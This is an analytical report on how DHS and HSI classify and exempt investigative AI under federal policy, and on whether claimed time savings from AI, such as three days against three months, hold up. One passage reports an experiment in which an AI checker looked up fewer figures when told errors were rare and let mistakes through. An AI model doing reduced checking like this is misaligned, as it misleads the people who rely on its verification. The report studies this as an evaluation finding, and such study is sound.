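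Agencies had a year to comply, until 3 April 2026, and had to safely stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. A Chief AI Officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where they can. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so it does not give a defendant the right to challenge evidence on the grounds that HSI skipped an assessment.

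### How DHS classified its AI

In January 2026 DHS listed 205 active uses, including those still in development. FedScoop counted them by class:

| Class | Active uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 51 | 25% |
| Presumed high-impact but determined not | 46 | 22% |
| Not high-impact | 108 | 53% |

If DHS had not exempted 46 uses that were presumed to be high-impact, its high-impact total would have been 97 instead of 51. Many of the 46 belonged to ICE and Customs and Border Protection. Agencies across the government exempted 110 such uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, so DHS accounts for about two-fifths of them.

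DHS still classes a larger share of its AI uses as high-impact than the government as a whole, which classes 12% that way. The Justice Department is a fairer comparison because it also investigates crime. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reported that the department classed 114 of its 315 uses, or 36%, as high-impact. The two departments do different work, so the gap does not prove that DHS applies the definition more narrowly.

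DHS published an updated AI inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the compliance deadline. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had filled in most of the missing information about safeguards for high-impact uses. DHS may have had those safeguards in place by April and been slow to report them, but the inventory doesn't show whether it did.

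The update also removed a few uses from the high-impact class. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased its previously published answers about safeguards. DHS said it downgraded a visa database because the database is an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision. Only one use, a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration, moved up to high-impact.

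ICE moved its licence plate reader back to pilot status without explanation, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. It also deleted the entries on safeguards, all of which had read "in progress". The pilot exemption could apply if ICE cut the tool back to a small trial. But if ICE changed only the label, it removed the tool from the requirements on paper while still using it as before.

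Some of the changes gave the public more information. ICE disclosed that a high-impact translation tool had been in use since June 2025, named the vendor and described the risks. It also retired two high-impact tools, one that screened job applicants and one that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, credited DHS for revisiting the inventory but called the revisions "puzzling and uneven". None of the changes that FedScoop described concerned financial analysis.

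### Whether Hatch's analysis would qualify

HSI has classed some of its planned AI uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. According to FedScoop, HSI's reasons were that the outputs support decisions without being a principal basis for them, and that people review them before anyone acts. HSI could give the same reasons for using AI on the famous person's records, since Hatch said his staff could verify the mapped transactions later.

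DHS exempted ELITE, the address-extraction tool used by ICE's deportation branch, on the grounds that it only extracts and tidies data, and that officers validate the results and decide what to do after a full investigation. The same explanation would fit the structuring of bank records almost exactly if "addresses" were changed to "payments". But in part of it, DHS uses a looser standard than the memorandum's "principal basis" test. DHS concludes that ELITE is not "a primary basis" for enforcement, but an output can be one of several principal bases without being the primary one.

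The presumption might not apply to Hatch's case. His team already had a suspect, so the AI did not have to identify one, but it could have identified others if the map showed who else received money. The presumption would also be relevant if the records came from seized computers or the case involved sanctions or export controls, because the list includes digital forensics and both of those areas. HSI's tools do more than organise records. ExecutiveGov reported that Investigative Analytics, HSI's new analysis system, helps agents "prioritize and validate targets".

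*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), from the government's personnel office, gives the most detailed official reading of "principal basis." It advises agencies to ask what actually justifies a decision. The AI's output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the records and bases the decision on that review. If the official merely approves the output, the output is a principal basis, regardless of the written procedure. Kupor consulted OMB, but his advice concerns job applications and applies to HSI only by analogy.

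Applied to a financial investigation, his test gives different answers for different uses of the same map:

| What an agent does | What justifies it | High-impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks a search warrant after comparing every payment in the sworn statement with the bank's page | The bank's records | Probably not |
| Seeks a warrant because software matched two names, without examining the match | The software's match | Yes |
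| Seeks to seize an account because 80% of its money came from one company | The software's reading of every payment | Probably, unless someone has checked the total |
| Recommends charges because the map shows no loan that would explain a payment | The software's failure to find one | Probably, unless someone has searched the records |

Kupor also expects the official to be able to reach the same result from the source documents. A hiring manager can do this by reading the whole application, but nobody can read terabytes of financial records. In Hatch's story, the boss said the team would not have attempted the analysis without AI, which makes Kupor's expectation harder for HSI to meet. Staff can check individual payments, but not a finding about the records as a whole.

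On the published facts, HSI could reasonably exempt extracting payments if agents check each payment they rely on. It would be harder to exempt identity matches, totals and conclusions that something is absent. HSI has to classify a use before it knows how agents will rely on each output, so it would be safer to class a tool that does all these things as high-impact.

The public might not learn which choice HSI made. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report some common uses of commercial AI together, including writing code, summarising long reports and charting data. If Hatch's team used an ordinary chatbot or coding agent, HSI might argue that the work fits one of those categories. If the work were high-impact, HSI would have to report it separately.

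### The argument over exemptions

Critics object most to the idea that human review makes AI less consequential. Just Security pointed out that DHS had used this reasoning for ICE tools that extract information from emails and phones, even though the information may end up in a prosecution. People also tend to defer to software, as experiments on checking AI output have found. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI plays any part in the decision.

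That test would be clearer, but it would cover almost everything HSI does with AI, including a search tool that helps an agent find a page she then reads herself. Kupor's approach offers the best argument for exempting such uses. The page justifies her decision, and she would decide the same way if a colleague had found it. Formal assessments take time and money, and an agency that had to produce one for every search tool might do them all badly.

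The high-impact label does not guarantee careful work either. The tax service's inspector general examined five high-impact AI uses that help choose which tax cases to pursue. Two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data-quality testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). But the inspector general could find these gaps because the label required the assessments. An agency that builds criminal cases can work with the label, as the Federal Bureau of Investigation does. Its high-impact uses include automated analysis that can narrow a list of suspects or prioritise leads, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*.

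Agencies also disclose less about exempted uses. OMB requires them to answer nine questions about risk, but only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. For an exempted use, the public normally gets a description and the agency's reason for exempting it. For a use classed as not high-impact, such as the system that summarises tips for ICE, the public doesn't get a reason either. Even all nine answers would leave out a lot, since seven of the questions are multiple choice and none requires an error rate.

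The case for an exemption also depends on how accurately the agency describes the tool. DHS described ELITE's output as limited to address data. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) cites reporting by 404 Media, which obtained the user guide, that ELITE shows potential deportation targets on a map, with a file on each person and a confidence score for the address. Those features may not all use AI, but an officer who plans a raid from the map is relying on more than a cleaned-up list of addresses.

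### Hatch's guardrails

Hatch told the conference that HSI has more guardrails on AI than other parts of DHS. M-25-21 does not support that claim, because it applies equally to Customs and Border Protection and the Coast Guard. It places fewer formal requirements on an exempted HSI tool than on a high-impact tool at either agency.

The guardrails he described come mostly from criminal procedure, including probable cause and discovery, and the strongest of them take effect when a case reaches court. They can be tougher than anything in M-25-21, since a defence lawyer has a reason to look for mistakes and an agency reviewer may not. But they do little for someone agents investigate but never charge. HSI's own rules, such as requiring investigators to document their use of AI, apply earlier but depend on HSI to enforce them. Federal record-keeping law can also apply without a trial. Under the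 National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, AI material that an agency relies on in a decision may be a federal record, which the agency can destroy only under an approved schedule.

M-25-21's safeguards are meant to catch errors before they affect anyone. For example, testing could reveal that a tool skips payments on scanned pages before agents use it on a real suspect. Testing is required whether or not prosecutors later bring charges, which matters for an office like Hatch's because not all of its reports lead to criminal cases.

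## How much time AI saves

HSI has made public only one comparison between AI and the manual process, Hatch's account of three days with AI against three months by hand. Three months is about 63 working days, which would make the AI 21 times faster. However, the three days probably exclude time spent checking the AI's work, and the three months is an estimate for manual work that nobody did.

### Three days against three months

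The three-month figure came from one employee answering Hatch's question after the AI had finished. People are bad at judging how much time AI saves, even when they have just done the work. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, timed 16 experienced software developers on 246 tasks and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. They took about 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, re-analysed METR's data and estimates that they misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points. The tools METR tested are long out of date, but the HSI employee's estimate was harder to make than the developers' because there was no manual work to look back on.

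The estimate could just as easily be too low. No team could read terabytes of records in three months, so the employee may have been thinking of a smaller job, such as reviewing the main bank accounts. In that case, the three-month figure covers less work than the AI did, and the comparison understates the time saved.

Then there is the checking. According to MeriTalk, Hatch said staff could verify the mapped transactions "later", which suggests that the checking came after the three days. Since HSI has to validate every step, that time belongs in the total, but nobody has published it. With an invented figure of 20 working days, the comparison looks like this:

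| Assumption | By hand | With AI | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking on either side | 63 days | 3 days | 21 |
| 20 days of checking for the AI route only | 63 days | 23 days | 2.7 |
| 20 days of checking for both | 83 days | 23 days | 3.6 |

A faster model would barely change the last two rows. With 20 days of checking on the AI side alone, even software that finished instantly could make the job only about three times faster.

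OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from professional work tasks, shows the same gap between the advertised speedup and the time saved. OpenAI announced that frontier models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. That figure compares the model's running time with the expert's working time. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every draft, GPT-5 could make the work at most 3.6 times faster, and only if every draft were perfect. If the expert redoes each unsatisfactory draft from scratch, the work is only about 1.1 times faster. GPT-5 is an old model now, but even a model that produced perfect drafts instantly would make the work at most 3.7 times faster, unless reviewing became quicker.

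The saving in staff time could also differ from the saving in calendar time, because Hatch did not give the size of the team for either figure. If five people worked on the records for all three days, they used 15 working days, and the saving is about fourfold compared with one analyst working for three months. If one person started the software on Friday and opened the results on Monday, HSI may have spent only a few hours of staff time, and the saving is far more than 21-fold.

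He also chose the example, and a speaker at a technology conference has little reason to choose a failure. If the team had tried the tool on three earlier cases, lost ten days on each, and then done the work by hand, those failures would have offset 30 of the 60 days saved on the fourth case.

Correcting mistakes can use up the rest of the time saved. Lijo proposes reporting the time saved together with the number of extra errors that reach the finished work, and calculating how much loss each error would have to cause to cancel the saving. In the second row of the table, AI saves 40 working days. If the finished map contained 20 more wrong payments than a manual one would have, the saving would disappear if each took two working days to correct. Agents who followed the wrong J. Marin for a week would lose more than two days to a single error. The manual map would also contain errors, and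 if it had more than the AI's, the tool would both save time and improve the work.

### Work that nobody would have attempted

If the team would not have tried the analysis without AI, as the boss said, then the AI added hours instead of saving them. Staff spent three days on the analysis, and more time checking it and following any leads it produced. HSI got a new investigation, or a new part of one, so the question is whether that was worth the hours.

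Nobody has reported what investigators learned from the map, so its value is unknown. Finding a hidden account that leads to a conviction could easily justify a month of work, but an analysis can also be fast and accurate without helping a case.

Without AI, the team would probably also have examined some of the records, as investigators usually do when they have too many. They might have spent two weeks on the famous person's three busiest accounts and asked the banks about the largest transfers. The proper comparison is then between what the team found in the full set and what it would have found in those three accounts. There might be no difference if the suspect kept everything in one place, but the whole case could depend on the other accounts if the suspect used 40 shell companies.

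A manager can count the three days as either three months saved or an investigation that would not otherwise have happened, but not both.

### The FBI's tips

Christopher Raia, deputy director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), made a similar claim in 2026. According to CBS News' *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says*, he said AI had cut the time between receiving a tip and acting on it from weeks to hours or even minutes. Algorithms at the bureau's National Threat Operations Center help pick out the most imminent threats from the hundreds or thousands of tips that arrive in a day.

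He supported the claim with one case. A North Carolina man had threatened online to attack a Black preschool, and AI moved the tip about him ahead of others. Agents arrested him quickly, and a court sentenced him in March to two years in prison. Raia said it might otherwise have taken days or weeks to get to the tip. Like Hatch's three months, that is an official's estimate of what would have happened without AI.

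Raia was describing how long a tip waits, not how much work it takes. Sorting a queue moves some tips forward and others back, so urgent tips can move much faster while the average wait stays the same. That helps with threats of violence if the sorting is accurate, but a serious tip ranked too low may wait longer than it would have under the old system. CBS News did not report how often that happens, or the typical wait before and after the change.

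Part of Raia's account resembles the boss's remark more than the three-month estimate. He said the FBI had been "sitting on a bunch of risk" because it lacked the people to analyse the tips. If agents never read some of those tips before, AI has given the bureau more to do, and the result shouldn't be described as time saved. Raia also talked about the recent fall in violent crime, but he credited a combination of causes and did not estimate AI's share.

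### The Serious Fraud Office and Rolls-Royce

Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes major fraud and bribery, has made such claims for longer, so there is a record of what followed. Rolls-Royce had given it about 30 million documents. Before investigators could read them, someone had to remove any covered by legal professional privilege, which protects a client's communications with a lawyer. Independent barristers used to do this by hand. According to the SFO's *AI powered ‘Robo-Lawyer’ helps step up the SFO’s fight against economic crime* (2018), a pilot system scanned for privileged material 2,000 times faster than a human lawyer and could process more than half a million documents a day.

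Those two figures imply that a lawyer reads about 250 documents a day. At that pace, one lawyer would have needed 120,000 working days, or about 480 years, to get through the Rolls-Royce files. In practice, the Serious Fraud Office would have hired a large team, narrowed the search or negotiated with the company over which documents to hand over, so the 2,000 figure describes the software's speed and doesn't show how much sooner the case could have ended. It also covers only the privilege check. The SFO added that AI had a lower error rate than human lawyers working alone, but gave no figures.

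The SFO announced that all its new cases would use an AI-powered review system called Axcelerate from April 2018. Years later its director, Nick Ephgrave, told the Law Society Gazette that the system had a machine-learning function the office "had not exploited". The office then tried the function on a live case, with the judge and the defence involved, to decide which documents it had to disclose. Ephgrave said this was 40% quicker than people could manage, with no loss of accuracy. If he meant that the work took 40% less time, it went about 1.7 times as fast. The pilot and the Rolls-Royce scan were different tasks, so their figures don't contradict each other. But the pilot's figure is much closer to the time saving an investigator would notice, because it covers a job that people in the case had to finish and defend.

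The SFO has not published the pilot's data. *The SFO publishes its 2025-26 Annual Report*, a commentary by the law firm HSF Kramer, notes that the annual report mentions technology-assisted review but gives few details.

The Serious Fraud Office has also had to go back over old work because of software faults. Its staff found an "encoding issue" in Axcelerate that affected how some words appeared in documents, so a search for one of those words could have missed a document that contained it. The office said the repair took some months and that it informed all the relevant defendants in its court cases.

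An older system, Autonomy Introspect, caused more work. It was ordinary document-search software, so its faults are not evidence against AI, but AI review tools also depend on files being loaded correctly. Luxton's *Update on the Serious Fraud Office's e-discovery review* reported that the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) had identified 66 past convictions to check and, with three left to review, had found nothing to cast doubt on any of them. In November 2025, staff discovered another fault, in how Autonomy unpacked files that contain other files. Some items may never have been available to review, and about 20 long-running cases may be affected, according to the Law Society Gazette. The SFO's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) says the office has begun a separate review of those cases.

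Apart from the months spent on the Axcelerate repair, none of these statements specifies how long the repairs and reviews took. Measuring only the time spent on the original search would have left out this later work. HSI could need similar repairs and reviews years after a three-day analysis if someone finds that its software skipped a type of file.

### Seizures and arrests with Athena

HSI's own figures measure results, not time saved. Shawn Fallah told ExecutiveGov that cases using Athena in fiscal 2025 had 60% more seizures and 30% more arrests, but he did not say what HSI compared those cases with.

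If HSI compared Athena cases with cases that did not use Athena, the Athena cases could show 60% more seizures even if the tool had no effect. Suppose a large investigation averages five seizures and a small one averages one, whatever software the agents use. If 55% of the Athena cases are large but only 25% of the others are, the Athena cases average 3.2 seizures and the others average 2.0. The 60% difference then arises only because agents used the tool when they had a lot of data to sort.

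Arrests could also lead to the use of Athena. Agents often seize phones when they arrest someone, and then need software to search the phones. Such a case counts as an Athena case with an arrest, although the arrest came first.

A comparison with the previous year would have a different problem, because 2025 was an unusual year at HSI. NBC Palm Springs' *Fentanyl Investigations and Seizures Dropped During Trump Immigration Crackdown, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports the department's inspector general's finding that HSI opened 24% fewer fentanyl investigations than in fiscal 2024 and that its fentanyl seizures fell by 39%. If supervisors dropped the weakest cases first, the remaining cases would look more productive with or without Athena. Athena may still have helped on the cases that agents had time for, but any gain there did not stop HSI's fentanyl investigations and seizures from falling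 overall.

### What controlled experiments have found

Reported savings depend heavily on where the baseline comes from. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) describes an AI tool that drafted summaries for two applications to begin testing new drugs. Drafting took 3.7 hours for one application, from 18,870 pages, and 2.6 hours for the other, from 11,425 pages. Based on past submissions, the researchers put the manual time at about 100 hours each and reported a saving of about 97%. Like Hatch's team, they measured the AI time but estimated the human time. They counted time only up to the first complete draft.

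Savings are much smaller when researchers time people both with and without AI and require them to complete the task. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, ran a randomised trial on a task similar to financial investigation. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but it must first check that the paperwork supports the claim. The researchers trained 66 law students to do this check and gave each student 12 real cases from Los Angeles, which averaged about 55 pages, some of them scanned. One group worked without AI, while the other used an assistant built on GPT-4.1 that recommended an answer on each of seven legal requirements and quoted the supporting passages.

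Students with the assistant spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, roughly 37 seconds instead of 49, and were 6.0% more accurate. They gained most when they had to search through pages for a fact. When judging whether the evidence supported the balance of the debt, they made 62% fewer errors and took 30% less time.

One requirement was to trace a debt's ownership from one buyer to the next, which is fairly similar to tracing money between accounts. The apparent time saving on this task was only 18%, too small for the researchers to rule out chance. In each group, six case reviews involved a real gap in the ownership chain, and each group caught only three. That is a very small sample, but the result fits experiments on checking AI output, which have found that people are better at confirming what is on a page than at noticing what is missing.

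The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working without it didn't make. They were also new to the task, and Worledge and colleagues timed only the review, not the work of building and tuning the assistant. That work adds little time per case when an agency uses a tool on thousands of similar cases, but HSI's financial cases vary more.

Lijo recalculates the results of another experiment, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which business consultants worked on a problem that the researchers had picked because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got it right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and got it right 60.0% of the time. They took 30% less time, but this was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes. A current model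 would probably solve that problem, but current models handle other problems badly, and an investigator may not know which ones.

In Lijo's own experiment, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, took the place of the human checker. It reviewed short briefs, each with nine figures from companies' official filings, and could look up any figure, with each lookup counted as a stated number of minutes. In one set of 40 briefs, 30% contained a wrong figure that Lijo had planted. When he told the model the true error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a mistake. By the times given in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of trouble later.

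An agency that uses one model to check another could have this same problem, though the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. A vendor's accuracy figure from clean documents could mislead in the same way as the false 3% if the real job involves bad scans.

Too much checking can also waste time and money. When Lijo planted no errors in the drafts, the cheaper model that wrote them made no mistakes in 140 briefs. Having a second model review them corrected nothing, and it more than doubled the cost and tripled the time compared with having the better model do the whole job. HSI might likewise be able to stop checking every line from a bank whose statements its software reads perfectly, but only after checking enough of them to know that it does.

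None of these experiments involved auditors or criminal investigators working through real bank records. They suggest that AI saves perhaps a quarter or a third of the time on suitable tasks when a person is responsible for the result. Larger savings are possible where software does most of the copying and little of it needs review. Turning terabytes of statements into structured data could well be work of that kind. Proving what the payments mean is closer to what the law students did.

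### Where HSI's hours went

The agency's leaders can decide how to use the time that AI frees. Fallah told ExecutiveGov that good technology gives agents and analysts time back "for the work that needs a person". HSI has not published how its staff used any time they got back, but the inspector general's report on fentanyl describes how they spent their working hours overall.

In fiscal 2025, HSI's hours on fentanyl fell by more than 250,000, while its hours on immigration enforcement rose by more than 1.7 million, or over 800%, according to Maryland Matters' *Fentanyl seizures plummet as Trump administration shifts focus to immigration* (2026). At one office, about 99% of the work was on immigration. Inspectors interviewed more than 100 agents from 11 field offices, who described an "all hands-on deck" approach that began in January 2025.

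AI did not cause this shift, and on the published evidence it could not have made up for it. If AI saved one analyst 60 working days in Hatch's case, it saved 480 hours. HSI would need about 520 such cases in a year to replace the hours its fentanyl work lost, or about 780 if each needed 20 days of checking.

The inspector general's figures cover fentanyl, and there is no equivalent figure for financial investigations. The closest source is a partisan letter that the Office of Rep. Goldman (2026) published in January. In it, 30 Democrats in Congress asked five inspectors general to examine how many white-collar crime investigators the administration had moved to immigration work. Several of the letter's figures go beyond the reports they are based on. Many of the figures came from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that had obtained ICE data.

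| Claim in the letter | What other reports of the data gave |
|---|---|
| HSI reassigned 90% of its workforce to ERO, ICE's deportation branch | Nearly 90% of HSI's agents, or 6,198 people, had some involvement in immigration enforcement |
| More than 1,700 employees of the tax service's criminal investigation branch went to ICE | More than 1,700 employees of the tax service as a whole |
| The administration diverted over 25,000 federal law enforcement staff | From nearly 15,000 federal agents to nearly 33,000 federal employees, depending on the count |

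The figure of 6,198 agents comes from FEDagent's *15,000 Federal Law Enforcement Agents Diverted for Immigration Efforts*. That is about 60% of HSI's 10,400 employees, many of whom are not agents. The tax service figure comes from Defense One's *Federal agencies have deployed nearly 33,000 employees to assist ICE* (2025), which described a few weeks in August 2025 and noted that some postings lasted only 60 days. The 25,000 figure may combine FEDagent's 15,000 federal agents with the roughly 10,000 state and local officers it also counted. Mother Jones' *Trump’s Deportation Machine Has Diverted Some 42,000 Crime Fighters From Other Tasks* (2025) put the federal number at roughly 28,000.

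The ICE data also have problems. Defense One reported that HSI had sent more than 12,000 employees to help ERO, more than HSI lists on its staff. The figure may include officers on loan from elsewhere or count some people twice.

The inspector general reported an increase of 1.7 million hours, or more than 800%, which implies that HSI spent a total of about 1.9 million hours on immigration in fiscal 2025. That is about as much as 950 people work in a full year. If 6,198 agents took part, most must have done so briefly or part-time, unless HSI recorded their postings to ERO elsewhere. So the Democrats were right that HSI moved a great deal of effort to immigration, but the claim that it reassigned 90% of its workforce is wrong. Only HSI's records can show whether its financial investigators lost more or less time than its drug investigators.

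### How HSI could measure the saving

The inspector general could report these figures because HSI records its staff's hours by type of investigation. It could use the same records, with a little more detail, to test Hatch's claim.

Closed cases would be the quickest place to start. HSI could choose perhaps 20 old financial investigations and pair them by number of pages, number of banks and share of scans. Analysts new to the cases would work on one from each pair with AI and the other without, with a coin toss deciding which. Every analysis would have to end in a chart of payments that the analyst would be willing to swear to. The time log would cover every step, from loading the files to correcting errors and preparing the records for the defence. HSI should use cases whose details never became public, since a model may have been trained on the court filings.

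If a collection is too big to process by hand, as the boss said this one was, the manual team could process a random 1% of the documents and HSI could multiply the time by 100. That would replace the three months recalled from memory with a measured figure. HSI could also give a team with AI and a team without it 200 hours each and compare what they find. This is the better test if HSI would have run a smaller investigation without AI.

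People who don't know which team produced which chart would then check both for errors. They would compare a sample of payments with the original pages and search a sample of the pages where the team had found nothing. Without checking both charts, HSI could not tell whether the AI had added mistakes or removed them.

Measuring court outcomes would require live cases and more time. HSI could randomly choose which of its 29 main field offices get a new tool first, then compare their cases with those of the offices still waiting for it. It would count the warrants, charges, convictions and rulings that excluded evidence, along with the people agents investigated because of a mistaken match. Comparing whole offices would avoid the problem with the Athena figures, because agents could no longer choose which cases count.

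Smaller effects take more cases to detect. Lijo calculates that METR's 246 tasks were enough to detect a change of about 25% in working time, and that detecting a 10% change would take about 1,350 tasks. A job that really went 21 times faster would be obvious after a few cases, but HSI might need years to detect a small rise in mistaken arrests.
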